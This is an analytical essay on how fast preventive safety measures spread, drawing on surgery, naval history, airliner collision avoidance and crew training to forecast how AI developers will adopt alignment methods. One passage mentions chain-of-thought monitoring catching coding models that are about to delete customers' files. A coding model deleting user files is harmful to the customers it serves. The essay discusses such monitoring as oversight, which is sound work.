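Some measures are still spreading when the forecaster collects the data. Statisticians call these cases censored because their lags are longer than the time elapsed so far, by an unknown amount. Leaving them out makes lags look too short, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

Averaging only the features that have reached half of registered vehicles underestimates how long adoption takes, because it leaves out slower ones. Of the twelve features in the institute's 2024 bulletin, only stability control and rear cameras had passed half by 2023, and each took about 20 years. Parking sensors were on 47% of vehicles after 28 years on sale, and front crash prevention was on 32% after 23 years.

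The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, keeps unfinished cases in the calculation. At each age when a case finishes, the analyst divides the number finishing by the number followed for at least that long. Eight of the features are less than 20 years old, so they count as unfinished up to their present ages and then drop out. Of the four that had been on sale for 20 years or more, two reached half of vehicles at about 20 years, so the estimated chance of reaching half within 20 years is 2 in 4, or 50%. The estimate is very rough because it rests on four cases and several of the features overlap, but it is better than treating 20 years as typical.

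Survivorship bias is harder to correct. A measure that nobody adopted has no curve to fit and usually no table of figures. Hybrid corn and Mansfield's twelve innovations were all successes. People remember the ignition interlock mainly because it caused a political fight, and many other safety ideas must have disappeared without one.

To avoid counting only the measures that were adopted, a forecaster can list the candidates before knowing what happened to them, for example every safety device that a regulator considered in a given year, and then follow all of them forward. The forecaster can then estimate separately the chance that a measure is ever adopted and the time it takes if it is. Suppose developers eventually use 4 of 10 published alignment methods, and 2 of those 4 come into use within five years. A curve fitted only to the adopted methods would give a 50% chance of adoption within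 five years, but the chance for a newly published method would be 20%, because only 2 of the 10 were adopted in that time.

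## Why prevention spreads more slowly than performance

Some measures spread slowly partly because their purpose is prevention. Rogers (1983), in *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, defined a preventive innovation as a new idea adopted to avoid an unwanted event that may or may not happen later. Examples are insurance, seat belts, vaccination, contraception and soil conservation. If Rogers was right that such measures spread more slowly than those that improve performance, most alignment methods start at a disadvantage.

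### Why the reward is weak

A farmer who plants better seed sees the result at harvest, but a driver who buckles up nearly always gets only a slightly less comfortable trip. The benefit of the seat belt is an injury that does not happen, and it comes at an unknown date, if at all. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to this delay. The chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) extends the argument to low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance.

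The benefit of a safety measure can be hard to see. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, and a measure would halve it. Over five years, the company has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident without the measure and a 95% chance with it. If it skips the measure, it will most likely see no harm, and its competitors will see no reason to act differently.

Economists add that the adopter often pays while other people benefit, which they call an externality. The yearly gain to the adopter is roughly:

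V = p × r × L × s − c

- p is the yearly chance of the harm without the measure.
- r is the fraction of that chance the measure removes.
- L is the total loss if the harm happens.
- s is the share of the loss that falls on the adopter.
- c is the yearly cost of the measure.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a safety measure that halves its 2% annual risk costs $3 million a year. The measure saves society an average of $10 million a year, more than it costs. But a company that would bear only 10% of the loss saves just $1 million a year, so it loses $2 million a year by adopting the measure. It would have to bear more than 30% of the loss to come out ahead. Lawsuits, fines and insurance premiums all raise the company's share.

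Externalities cannot explain why drivers left seat belts unused for years, because drivers bear much of the harm themselves. An AI developer whose model harms outsiders faces both the externality and whatever kept drivers from wearing belts.

### Ether and carbolic acid

Nineteenth-century surgery is a close comparison. On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the surgeon Henry Bigelow published an account a month later. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December. Within seven years, nearly every hospital in Britain and the United States had adopted anaesthesia, according to *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013).

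Joseph Lister published a method for killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid in 1867. Two decades later, surgeons at the same Boston hospital still washed their hands with little care and reused sea sponges without sterilising them. Lister's recommendations took about a generation to become routine.

Gawande points to two reasons why anesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and infection appeared well after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work calmer, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Gawande doubts that money or complexity explains the difference. Painless surgery attracted paying patients, but a lower death rate would have too. Anesthesia was also hard to use, since ether inhalers needed constant adjustment and a wrong dose of chloroform could kill, but surgeons persevered and created a new medical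 specialty.

One operation was enough to show a surgeon that ether worked, but antisepsis was much harder to judge by trying it. Of 35 amputation patients Lister treated before adopting antisepsis, 16 died, compared with 6 of 40 afterwards. Despite this large improvement, a surgeon who tried the method on one amputee and saw the patient live had learned little, because 54% lived without it and 85% with it.

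The comparison simplifies the history of anesthesia. The seven-year lag starts at a persuasive public demonstration in 1846, but the chemist Humphry Davy had proposed in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated with ether in 1842 but did not publish until 1849. Adoption by a hospital also did not mean that every patient received ether, since many surgeons withheld it for operations they considered minor.

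Antisepsis spread faster in Germany than in Boston. Richard von Volkmann, a leading German surgeon, adopted it in 1872, and other German clinics followed during that decade. German surgeons could not see germs either, and carbolic acid burned their hands too, so these obstacles cannot explain the whole delay elsewhere. Many doctors still disputed germ theory, and Lister kept revising the technique, eventually giving up the carbolic spray.

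### Citrus and the navy's other innovations

The navy's 48-year delay in adopting citrus after Lind's trial is one of Rogers's main examples of slow diffusion. Rogers blames rival remedies, each with its own champions, and Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine. Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific also did not support citrus.

Naval history also suggests that weapons spread faster than preventive measures. The Royal Navy adopted the carronade, a short gun that fired heavy shot at close range, in 1779. By early 1781, more than 400 of its ships carried carronades.

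But the evidence for citrus was weaker than Rogers's account implies. Lancaster probably never planned an experiment and just had lemon juice aboard one ship. Lind tested six remedies on 12 men, so only two men got fruit. He described the trial in a few paragraphs of a long book, published in 1753, in which he blamed scurvy on several causes, including damp air that blocked perspiration. He also recommended heating the juice for hours to make a syrup that would keep on long voyages. The heat destroyed most of the vitamin C, which nobody identified until the twentieth century. A captain who tried the syrup could reasonably have concluded that citrus did not work.

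Better evidence came in 1794, when the warship Suffolk made a 23-week voyage to India with a daily ration of lemon juice and had no serious outbreak of scurvy. The following year, the Admiralty agreed to issue juice generally. The lag is one year if measured from the Suffolk's voyage.

Scurvy also fits the theory of prevention poorly. It was common, citrus cured sick men within days, and the navy itself lost crews to the disease. Confusion about what worked explains the delay in adopting citrus better than a hidden benefit does.

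Copper sheathing protected wooden hulls from shipworm and also made ships faster by keeping weed off. The Royal Navy first tried it in 1761 and found that the copper corroded the iron bolts. It still coppered most of its fleet between 1779 and 1782, in the middle of a war and before the bolt problem was fully solved, because officers wanted the speed.

### Preventive measures that spread quickly

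A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and shines light through it to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Anaesthetists use it to notice falling oxygen before it damages the brain or heart. A model designed for operating rooms went on sale in the United States in 1983. The American Society of Anesthesiologists encouraged the use of pulse oximeters in 1986 and required this kind of oxygen monitoring from 1990, about seven years after the launch.

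Pulse oximeters spread without proof that they saved lives. In 1993 Danish researchers reported a trial of 20,802 surgical patients in which staff with oximeters detected low oxygen 19 times as often as staff without them, but the researchers found no significant difference in deaths or overall complications.

Anaesthetists had other reasons to want a pulse oximeter. It beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch drops as oxygen falls, so they could hear trouble developing and correct it within seconds. Potential disasters, which were rare, became small problems that staff fixed during ordinary work. Anaesthetists also faced lawsuits when patients suffered brain damage, and some malpractice insurers charged them less if they used the monitors. This liability raised s in the formula above.

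Antilock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, also spread quickly without a mandate. *New Safety Tech Takes Decades to Hit Entire Car Market*, a Cars.com article, dates their introduction to 1985 and reports a projection that they would reach 95% of cars on the road by 2015. Front airbags, which regulators did require, took from 1984 to 2016. By the article's calculation, the slow turnover of cars sets a minimum of 24 years, so antilock brakes were projected to take about six years longer than that. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did not consider it proven that they had saved many lives, but drivers could feel them working, and carmakers could sell them as better brakes.

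Public alarm can also speed up prevention. In Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE), police officers teach schoolchildren to refuse drugs. The programme began in Los Angeles in 1983 with 30 officers and reached about 25 million American children in about ten years, though evaluations of such programmes found only modest effects on drug use. As the programme grew, the share of Americans who called drugs the country's most important problem rose from zero in 1985 to 54% in mid-1989, then fell to 4% by 1991. Schools could show parents they were acting by putting a uniformed officer in the classroom.

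Innovations that improve performance can also spread slowly. Rogers describes the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak designed in the 1930s to be faster than the standard QWERTY layout. Some seventy years later, almost nobody used it. A practised typist needs about a week to learn it, and manufacturers and typing teachers had an interest in keeping the old layout. Economists have since questioned whether the Dvorak layout was ever much faster, so typists may have judged that the gain did not justify a week of learning.

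### How much of the gap is due to prevention

| Measure | Clock | Lag in years | When the adopter notices a benefit | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | Demonstration (1846) to nearly all US and British hospitals (1853) | 7 | During the first operation | Patient and surgeon |
| Antisepsis | Lister's reports (1867) to routine use | About a generation | After many operations | Mostly the patient |
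| Citrus | Lind's trial (1747) to naval issue (1795) | 48 | Within days, if the juice is fresh | Sailors and the navy |
| Carronade | Naval adoption (1779) to over 400 ships (1781) | 2 | In the first close fight | Officers and crew |
| Pulse oximeter | Operating-room model (1983) to professional requirement (1990) | 7 | Within seconds of a problem | Patient and anaesthetist |

The table measures lags to different endpoints, so it supports only rough comparisons. Still, the pulse oximeter prevents harm and took about as long to spread as ether, so prevention alone does not make a measure slow. The slow measures lacked quick feedback, made the adopter's work harder, or rested on evidence that informed people still disputed. Preventive measures often have the first two problems, which is why they tend to lag.

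If a generation means 20 to 25 years, antisepsis took roughly three times as long as ether to spread. That ratio overstates how much being preventive slowed antisepsis, because it was also laborious, painful to use and tied to a disputed theory.

Research on farming supports the same conclusion. Griliches had attributed the spread of hybrid corn to profit, but *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* cites later work in Iowa that concluded profit and observability together mattered most. Among small-scale American farmers, innovations that reduced discomfort spread faster, while profitability made no clear difference. Surgeons who welcomed ether and disliked carbolic acid behaved much like those farmers.

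Some of the gap remains even when a measure is cheap and simple. In a hospital in northern India, Gawande watched a nurse wrap a newborn separately from its mother in a very cold room. Holding the baby against the mother's skin costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had learned this in training and offered it, but the mother said she was too cold. The baby looked fine, so the nurse did not insist. Any harm would have appeared days later, at home. One visit proves little, but neither cost nor ignorance was the obstacle there.

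### Rogers's five strategies

Rogers proposed five ways to speed up preventive innovations:

1. Change how people perceive the measure, mainly by stressing its relative advantage.
2. Recruit champions, people with influence who will promote it.
3. Change the group's norms through peer support.
4. Put the message into entertainment, such as television dramas.
5. Activate peer networks, so that people hear about the measure from others like themselves.

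The evidence on how to speed up the spread of prevention comes mostly from public health. Prevention campaigns that drew on diffusion theory tended to do better than others, according to *The diffusion of innovations perspective*. In *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Murcott describes a heart disease campaign run from Stanford University that tested messages on its intended audience first and featured credible people, such as some who had lost weight. Rogers was one of the campaign's investigators, so this is not a neutral endorsement of the theory. American advertising for seat belts achieved little until laws and policing backed it up.

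Champions and peer norms might change what a frontier developer does, but television dramas are unlikely to. Few people decide how to train a model, and many of them know one another. Payments and other incentives are less dependable than champions and peer norms. According to *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, incentives bring in more adopters, but people who adopted partly for the reward have less reason to continue. A company that takes up a monitoring method to win one contract may drop it when the contract ends.

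### The prediction for alignment methods

An alignment method that also improves the product should spread faster than one that only prevents harm. Training on human ratings is the natural case to check. To test this fairly, a forecaster would sort methods into these two groups before looking up when companies adopted them. If developers adopted the purely protective methods just as quickly, the prediction would be wrong.

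Alignment pretraining is more like antisepsis than ether, because its only benefit is preventing harm and it slightly reduces a model's capabilities. However, it takes much less work than Lister's antiseptic method.

Companies could adopt chain-of-thought monitoring quickly or slowly, depending on how they use it. If a company uses it only to look for a rare catastrophic plan, staff may see nothing but false alarms for months. If the monitor also catches coding models that are about to delete customers' files, engineers will see it work every week, as anaesthetists did with the oximeter. A forecaster should therefore ask how a company would use the method day to day, and predict a shorter lag for the second use.

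A safety technology that spreads quickly for commercial reasons may not prevent much harm. Buyers paid for antilock brakes to get better braking, and the feature spread widely without clear evidence that it saved many lives. Developers may likewise keep the part of an alignment method that pleases customers and leave out the part that prevents serious harm. A forecast question about adoption should therefore specify the protective part.

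## Collision avoidance in airliners and the wait for a law

In 1955 American airlines began looking for a device that would warn pilots of a collision with another aircraft. The US deadline for installing one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in airliners with more than 30 seats fell in December 1993, 38 years after the search began. The history of TCAS is a closer guide to AI companies than the seat belt's, because the managers of 149 airlines decided whether to use it, and a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), worked on the technology with them.

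### How TCAS works

TCAS relies on transponders, radio units that most aircraft already carried so that controllers could identify them on radar. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described the version for larger airliners, TCAS II, in *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989). It works in five steps:

1. The unit sends out a radio signal, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply automatically.
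2. A computer works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. Many transponders also report altitude.
3. The computer divides the distance by the speed at which it is shrinking, which gives the time until the two aircraft are closest.
4. About 40 seconds before that point, the crew hears a warning and sees the other aircraft on a display.
5. At about 25 seconds, the crew gets an instruction to climb or descend. The threshold is 20 seconds near the ground and 30 at high altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

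Time is a better trigger than distance because closing speeds vary widely. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots are more than 6 nautical miles apart 25 seconds before they meet. A jet closing on another from behind at 120 knots is less than a nautical mile away 25 seconds before reaching it.

How much protection an airline gets from TCAS II depends on what other aircraft carry.

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What the crew with TCAS II gets |
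|---|---|
| TCAS II | A warning and an instruction, coordinated with the other crew |
| Transponder that reports altitude | A warning and an instruction, but the other crew may know nothing |
| Transponder without altitude | A warning only |
| No working transponder | Nothing |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported estimates of this effect in *FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1988). The MITRE Corporation, an FAA contractor, estimated that without TCAS II, aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other about once in 100,000 flight hours. It projected that TCAS II would cut this rate by 58%, or by about 95% if every other aircraft also reported its altitude. Airlines could not achieve the larger reduction alone, because it depended on equipment in other people's aircraft.

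Owners of small aircraft had less reason to care about collisions with airliners, since only 29 of the 329 midair collisions in US airspace from 1975 to 1986 involved a commercial carrier. Their association supported wider use of altitude reporting but opposed requiring its members to install even TCAS I, a cheaper version that warns pilots without telling them how to respond.

### The search for a workable device

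On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The airlines intensified their search for a collision avoidance system, and by the 1970s manufacturers had several devices to offer. The FAA tested three of them between 1972 and 1976. Their main flaw was that they warned a crew only if the other aircraft carried the same system. Since no aircraft carried any of them, the first buyer would have gained nothing, and the FAA concluded that the devices would need a federal mandate.

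The FAA chose its own design in 1976, the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS). BCAS could detect the transponders that over 100,000 aircraft, about 65% of the fleet, already had, so not everyone needed to buy it at once. But the engineering took longer than the FAA had expected. In busy airspace the signals caused too much radio interference, and the fix required expensive equipment on the ground.

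On September 25, 1978, a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet hit a small Cessna near San Diego, killing 144 people. A controller had told the airline crew about the Cessna, but they lost sight of it. The FAA planned to ask for comments in March 1979 on a rule that would require every airliner to carry the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS) by January 1985. BCAS was not ready, and no airliner had to carry a collision avoidance system by that date.

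In June 1981 the FAA's head, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would develop TCAS, an improved BCAS that needed no ground equipment. Piedmont Airlines flew early equipment on two jets from November 1981 to March 1982, but only to record how it performed, and the crews could not see its output. The next trial on scheduled flights did not begin until March 1987. In between, a joint government-industry committee published a first technical standard in 1983, and the FAA missed its target of having TCAS II available nationwide by mid-1985.

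### Cerritos and the 1987 law

On August 31, 1986, an Aeromexico airliner and a small Piper plane collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 82 people. Within weeks the FAA dropped its voluntary approach to collision alerts. Its administrator, Donald Engen, told reporters, "We're going to force the issue," according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*.

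The FAA proposed a rule in August 1987. Congress went further on December 30, 1987, with a law that allowed 18 months for certifying TCAS II and another 30 for installing it. The deadline was December 30, 1991, for every airliner with more than 30 seats, including foreign ones flying to the United States. The law also ordered the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders in more airspace. This was essential because the Piper at Cerritos had a transponder that did not report altitude, so TCAS II in the airliner could have warned the crew but could not have told them whether to climb or descend.

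Piedmont ordered 81 units in November 1987, a month before the law and three months after the FAA proposed its rule. It had been testing the equipment since 1981. The order is therefore weak evidence of voluntary adoption. It mostly shows that an airline familiar with a device will buy early once a mandate is likely.

The economic case for TCAS II was weak. In its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the FAA estimated that equipping and operating large airliners would cost $583 million over 15 years. It expected between two and seven collisions in that time without further safety measures, and valued preventing them at $207 million to $724 million. At about $103 million per collision, TCAS II had to prevent about six to cover its cost, close to the top of the range. The FAA also attributed some of the benefit to the transponder rule. Airlines comparing costs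 and benefits on their own would probably have waited to install it.

The law's requirement depended on the number of passenger seats, so it did not cover aircraft that carried only cargo. The FAA closed most of that gap in 2003 with *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a rule based on aircraft weight.

### Why the deadline moved to 1993

The airlines had done a rapid safety retrofit before. In December 1974, after a series of crashes into terrain, the FAA gave them one year to install a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The technology was fairly mature, but false alarms made pilots distrust it. The FAA added six months, and some airlines did not finish until the end of 1976. The crash rate then fell sharply, although some later crashes involved pilots who had ignored the device or switched it off.

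Installing TCAS II was a much larger job. In *Implementing TCAS*, the second part of its report, OTA estimated that each aircraft would need 500 to 1,000 hours of labour and about five days on the ground. The industry would need roughly 1,000 more technicians, and the staff doing this work were also installing wind-shear warnings. Large jets had an overhaul long enough for the work only about once every four years, so with two years left before the deadline, airlines would have to take about half the fleet out of service just to install TCAS II. Many large airlines told OTA they would meet the deadline if they had to, but smaller ones might not.

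OTA also worried about safety. Airlines could save money by delaying delivery, so the share of aircraft with TCAS II might jump from under 10% to over 80% in a year. If widespread use exposed a flaw, airlines would already have installed TCAS II on most aircraft. OTA recommended equipping 15 to 30% of the fleet during 1990 and studying the results.

Congress responded in December 1989 with *Public Law 101-236*, which ordered a year-long evaluation and let the FAA extend the deadline by up to two years. Gambarani (1990), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*, attributes the change to concern about the schedule and about the effect on air traffic control. The FAA took the full two years and set a phased schedule ending on December 30, 1993 (FAA, 1994).

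### How much of the delay was technical

| Period | Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1976 | 21 | No device that worked well in busy airspace without a universal mandate |
| 1976–1981 | 5 | Radio interference |
| 1981–1986 | 5 | Slow testing and no assured buyers |
| 1986–1993 | 7 | Rulemaking, certification and installation |

The lack of a legal requirement mattered most between 1981 and 1986. An FAA official complained to the Los Angeles Times that private companies had taken no initiative to develop and sell a product. The airlines' trade association blamed technology and funding, and Engen said there was enough blame for everybody. GAO found that the FAA's proposal to require TCAS I had strengthened manufacturers' interest by showing them who the first customers would be. Makers of TCAS II probably lacked that assurance earlier in the decade.

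TCAS II still had defects after Cerritos. United Airlines flew two equipped aircraft for 2,066 hours in 1988, and their crews received 933 warnings and 68 instructions to climb or descend, or about one instruction every 30 hours. United considered the system highly desirable but wanted changes to prevent unnecessary alerts. The software also had a more dangerous flaw: if the other aircraft changed course after TCAS II had issued an instruction, the unit could mark its advice invalid and leave the crew without guidance. Engineers corrected this before the airlines equipped their fleets, but a mandate in 1983 could have put the flaw in thousands of aircraft.

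The technical problems and the lack of a legal requirement were connected, though. Engineers found the defects by flying the equipment with airline crews, and there were no such flights for five years. An earlier mandate with a long deadline would probably have brought the trials forward and might have saved three to five of the 38 years.

The case for a larger saving rests on the devices of the 1970s. Commenting on the FAA's proposal, James Pope argued that an alternative system was ready and that 770 people had died in preventable collisions while the FAA developed TCAS. The FAA said that GAO had investigated these allegations twice and found no basis for them. In the FAA's own tests, the earlier devices had also performed poorly in dense traffic.

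Thirty-eight years is too long to use in a forecast because it includes the time needed to invent the device. The 1993 deadline came 12 years after the FAA chose TCAS in 1981 and 6 years after the 1987 law.

### Überlingen and the fall in collisions

On July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working TCAS II units. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS II instructed them to climb, while the DHL crew's instructed them to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

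During the American rulemaking, one commenter argued that TCAS needed a standard, mandatory response from crews. The FAA replied in 1989 that it did not consider this necessary or appropriate. American rules did not govern either crew at Überlingen, but international guidance was ambiguous too. After the collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicts with it, and airlines had to change their training. The FAA's booklet on TCAS II describes a software update, Version 7.1, that improved how units reverse an instruction when two aircraft are climbing or descending together. The update came out in 2010, eight years after the collision.

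The overall record is still good. Large airliners had two midair collisions in US airspace in the 15 years before 1989. At that rate there would have been about four between 1994 and 2024, but there were no fatal ones. The chance of that happening by luck is about 2%, and growing traffic should have made collisions more likely. TCAS does not account for all of the improvement, because altitude-reporting transponders spread at the same time and controllers' equipment improved. The FAA said in 1989 that it could not separate the effects of the TCAS and transponder rules. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that about 25,000 TCAS units were in use worldwide by 2011.

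### ADS-B In and the 2025 collision

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, alerted the crew to traffic about 20 seconds before the collision. It did not instruct them to climb or descend because those instructions are disabled close to the ground, where a sudden manoeuvre could itself cause a crash.

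The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, made recommendations on two newer technologies. The first, ACAS X, is the planned successor to TCAS II. Its engineers derive the advice it gives by optimising over a very large number of possible encounters instead of writing the rules by hand. This should reduce unnecessary alerts and may allow protection at lower altitudes. The second is ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it, and an aircraft with ADS-B In receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the crew in the cockpit.

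ADS-B Out has been compulsory in busy US airspace since 2020, but ADS-B In is not. The NTSB had recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008 (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026), 17 years before the collision. *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports the board's view that wider use of ADS-B could have prevented the collision, and that 47 of the board's 50 recommendations remain open.

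Like TCAS, ADS-B In depends on other aircraft. The Black Hawk was not broadcasting its position. A military exemption had allowed flights without this broadcast, and according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the bill would narrow the exemption so that routine and proficiency flights no longer qualify.

The bill had not become law as of December 7, 2026. The Senate unanimously passed one version in December 2025, the House passed another in April 2026, and the two chambers then negotiated for months, mainly over military aircraft. On November 20, Senator Jerry Moran said it would not be a shock if the debate ran into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). Congressional leaders announced a final agreement on December 7. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh,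 2026) reports that the agreement would require ADS-B In by December 31, 2031, on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. For ACAS X, it only directs the FAA to write a plan for advancing the system. Both chambers still have to approve the bill, probably in a year-end package, and the president has to sign it.

If Congress passes the bill and the deadline holds, the lag from the first recommendation will be 23 years. It may be longer, because earlier deadlines slipped. The ground-warning rule took up to two years instead of one, and the TCAS II deadline was extended from four years to six. Lopez reported in FlightGlobal that the FAA also moved the TCAS I deadline for smaller airliners from February to December 1995.

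### Disasters and devices that are ready

| Collision | State of the technology | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon (1956) | No workable device | More research, but no requirement for decades |
| San Diego (1978) | BCAS prototype with an interference problem | Plan for a mandate by 1985, which did not happen |
| Cerritos (1986) | TCAS II standard published, equipment flown on airliners | FAA decision within weeks, law in 16 months |
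| Washington (2025) | ADS-B In receivers already on sale | Agreement on a bill in 22 months, not yet law |

A disaster speeds up adoption most when a tested device already exists. The Grand Canyon collision killed more people than Cerritos, but it could not lead to a mandate because nobody had built the equipment. A 1976 collision over Croatia killed 176 people, more than either, but again no device was ready for airlines to buy. Investigators blamed controllers and the crews' poor lookout, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

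The Washington collision shows the limit of this pattern. ADS-B In was more mature in 2025 than TCAS II had been in 1986, yet Congress took longer to agree on a law, partly because the military was defending an exemption. Four American collisions are too few to estimate reliably how often a disaster leads to a mandate. A device can also be ready long before a disaster occurs, as ADS-B In was for 17 years.

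For an alignment method, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a serious incident separately from the chance of adoption after one. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of happening within three years. If the method is ready, developers have an 80% chance of adopting it in that time if the incident happens and a 20% chance if it does not, so the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If the method is an untested prototype, the incident might raise the chance of adoption only from 5% to 15%, for an overall chance of 8%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it can be worth finishing and testing a method that no company yet wants.

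## Crew resource management and its spread between airlines

Crew resource management (CRM) spread through the same airlines as TCAS II over much the same years, but its adoption is harder to count. An airliner either carries TCAS II or does not, whereas CRM is a kind of training, and courses with that name have ranged from a few hours in a classroom to regular practice in a flight simulator.

### What crews practise

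CRM teaches the people running a flight to share information, divide the work and speak up when they think the captain is wrong. It also teaches captains to invite such challenges. GAO's *Human Factors* (1997) gives two examples. A pilot who changes the aircraft's altitude announces the new figure and keeps pointing at the altitude indicator until the other pilot points to it too and repeats the figure. If the flight has to divert to another airport, the captain has the first officer get out the maps, warn the flight attendants and make the announcement to passengers. This frees the captain to fly, talk to controllers and check the weather.

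Crews rehearse these habits in line-oriented flight training (LOFT), in which a captain and first officer fly a whole trip in a simulator and face problems ranging from a change of runway to an engine fire. Most of the problems have no single right answer (Young, 2025, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*), and instructors grade how the pilots communicated as well as how they flew. The FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2001) recommends videotaping the session so that the crew can watch themselves, then erasing the tape so that they feel free to be candid.

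Before CRM, airlines trained and tested pilots mainly as individuals. In some simulator sessions the instructor sat in the second pilot's seat while also running the simulator, so there was no real crew to observe. Captains also expected obedience. The author Ernest Gann, whom Young quotes, wrote that his job as a copilot was to work the landing gear and flaps on command, keep the log and the flight plan, and keep his mouth shut.

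### Two crashes and a bulletin

On March 27, 1977, at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in poor visibility without clearance, while a Pan American 747 was still on the runway. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, and the captain answered emphatically that it had. The collision killed 583 people, more than any other aviation accident.

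On December 28, 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing-gear problem. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. Voice recordings showed that crew members had tried to warn the captain about the fuel, according to Portland Monthly (2013), but the NTSB concluded that they had lacked "assertiveness" and blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel.

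In 1979 the NTSB recommended that the FAA have its inspectors urge airlines to teach "flight deck resource management", meaning participative management for captains and assertiveness for everyone else. The two agencies' letters appear in FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*. The FAA issued a bulletin to its inspectors in November 1979, and in March 1980, 15 months after the crash, the NTSB closed the recommendation as satisfied. But the bulletin did not require airlines to act, and the legal deadline for training pilots came 18 years later.

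### From one airline to a federal rule

NASA held a workshop for the industry in 1979, where researchers traced most of the human errors behind airline crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines that attended committed to developing courses. United, the airline involved in the Portland crash, started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. According to the magazine Professional Pilot, every pilot attended for nearly a week and spent most of that time in role-playing exercises.

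| Date | Event | Reported extent of the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | First NASA workshop | Many airlines plan courses; KLM already teaches human factors |
| 1981 | United's programme | One comprehensive US programme |
| 1986 | Second NASA workshop | "A growing number" of airlines worldwide |
| 1988 | Review for Congress | "Some airlines" |
| 1995 | Federal rule | 35% of US airline pilots, by the FAA's estimate of one voluntary programme |
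| 1997 | GAO's audit | All 10 major US airlines, at least in the classroom |
| March 1998 | Deadline | Compulsory for all US airline pilots |

Descriptions from the 1980s are too vague to fit an adoption curve to. Airlines adopted the training voluntarily in those years, and the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that no data yet proved it effective. The FAA offered an incentive by allowing United and Pan American to check their crews once a year instead of every six months.

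A joint government and industry task force recommended in June 1988 that the FAA require CRM training. The FAA published an advisory circular on CRM in 1989, which airlines were free to ignore, and in October 1990 it launched the voluntary Advanced Qualification Program (AQP). An airline that joined could design its own pilot training instead of meeting fixed hour requirements. In return, it had to give every flight crew CRM and LOFT, and build CRM into the teaching of technical skills. *Cockpit Resource Management* (Brunetti, 1990) cites an FAA estimate that large airlines could save more than $7 million through the program, even after paying for the extra training. The FAA tied a preventive measure to something airlines already wanted, which probably helped it spread.

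Eight of the ten major airlines joined: United in 1991, Delta in 1992, Alaska, American, Northwest and US Airways in 1994, Trans World in 1995 and Continental in 1997. Half of the ten had joined within four years of the launch. Retraining their pilots took much longer. By September 1997 Delta had 60% of its pilots in the new training, United 50% and Northwest 23%, while the other five had none. The airlines expected to finish between 2000 and 2005, so half of the ten would finish about 11 years after the launch.

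Most smaller airlines did not adopt CRM training voluntarily, so the FAA made it compulsory. Its rule, *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995), barred airlines from using pilots who had not completed an approved course by March 19, 1998. Flight attendants and dispatchers had another year. University of Texas psychologists studying the training said these periods were too long. The FAA replied that with over 76,000 flight crew members to train, a shorter deadline would force airlines to hold courses outside their normal schedule. British regulators had set requirements earlier, in circulars from 1993 and 1995, according to the UK CAA's *Flight Crew CRM Training Standards* (1998).

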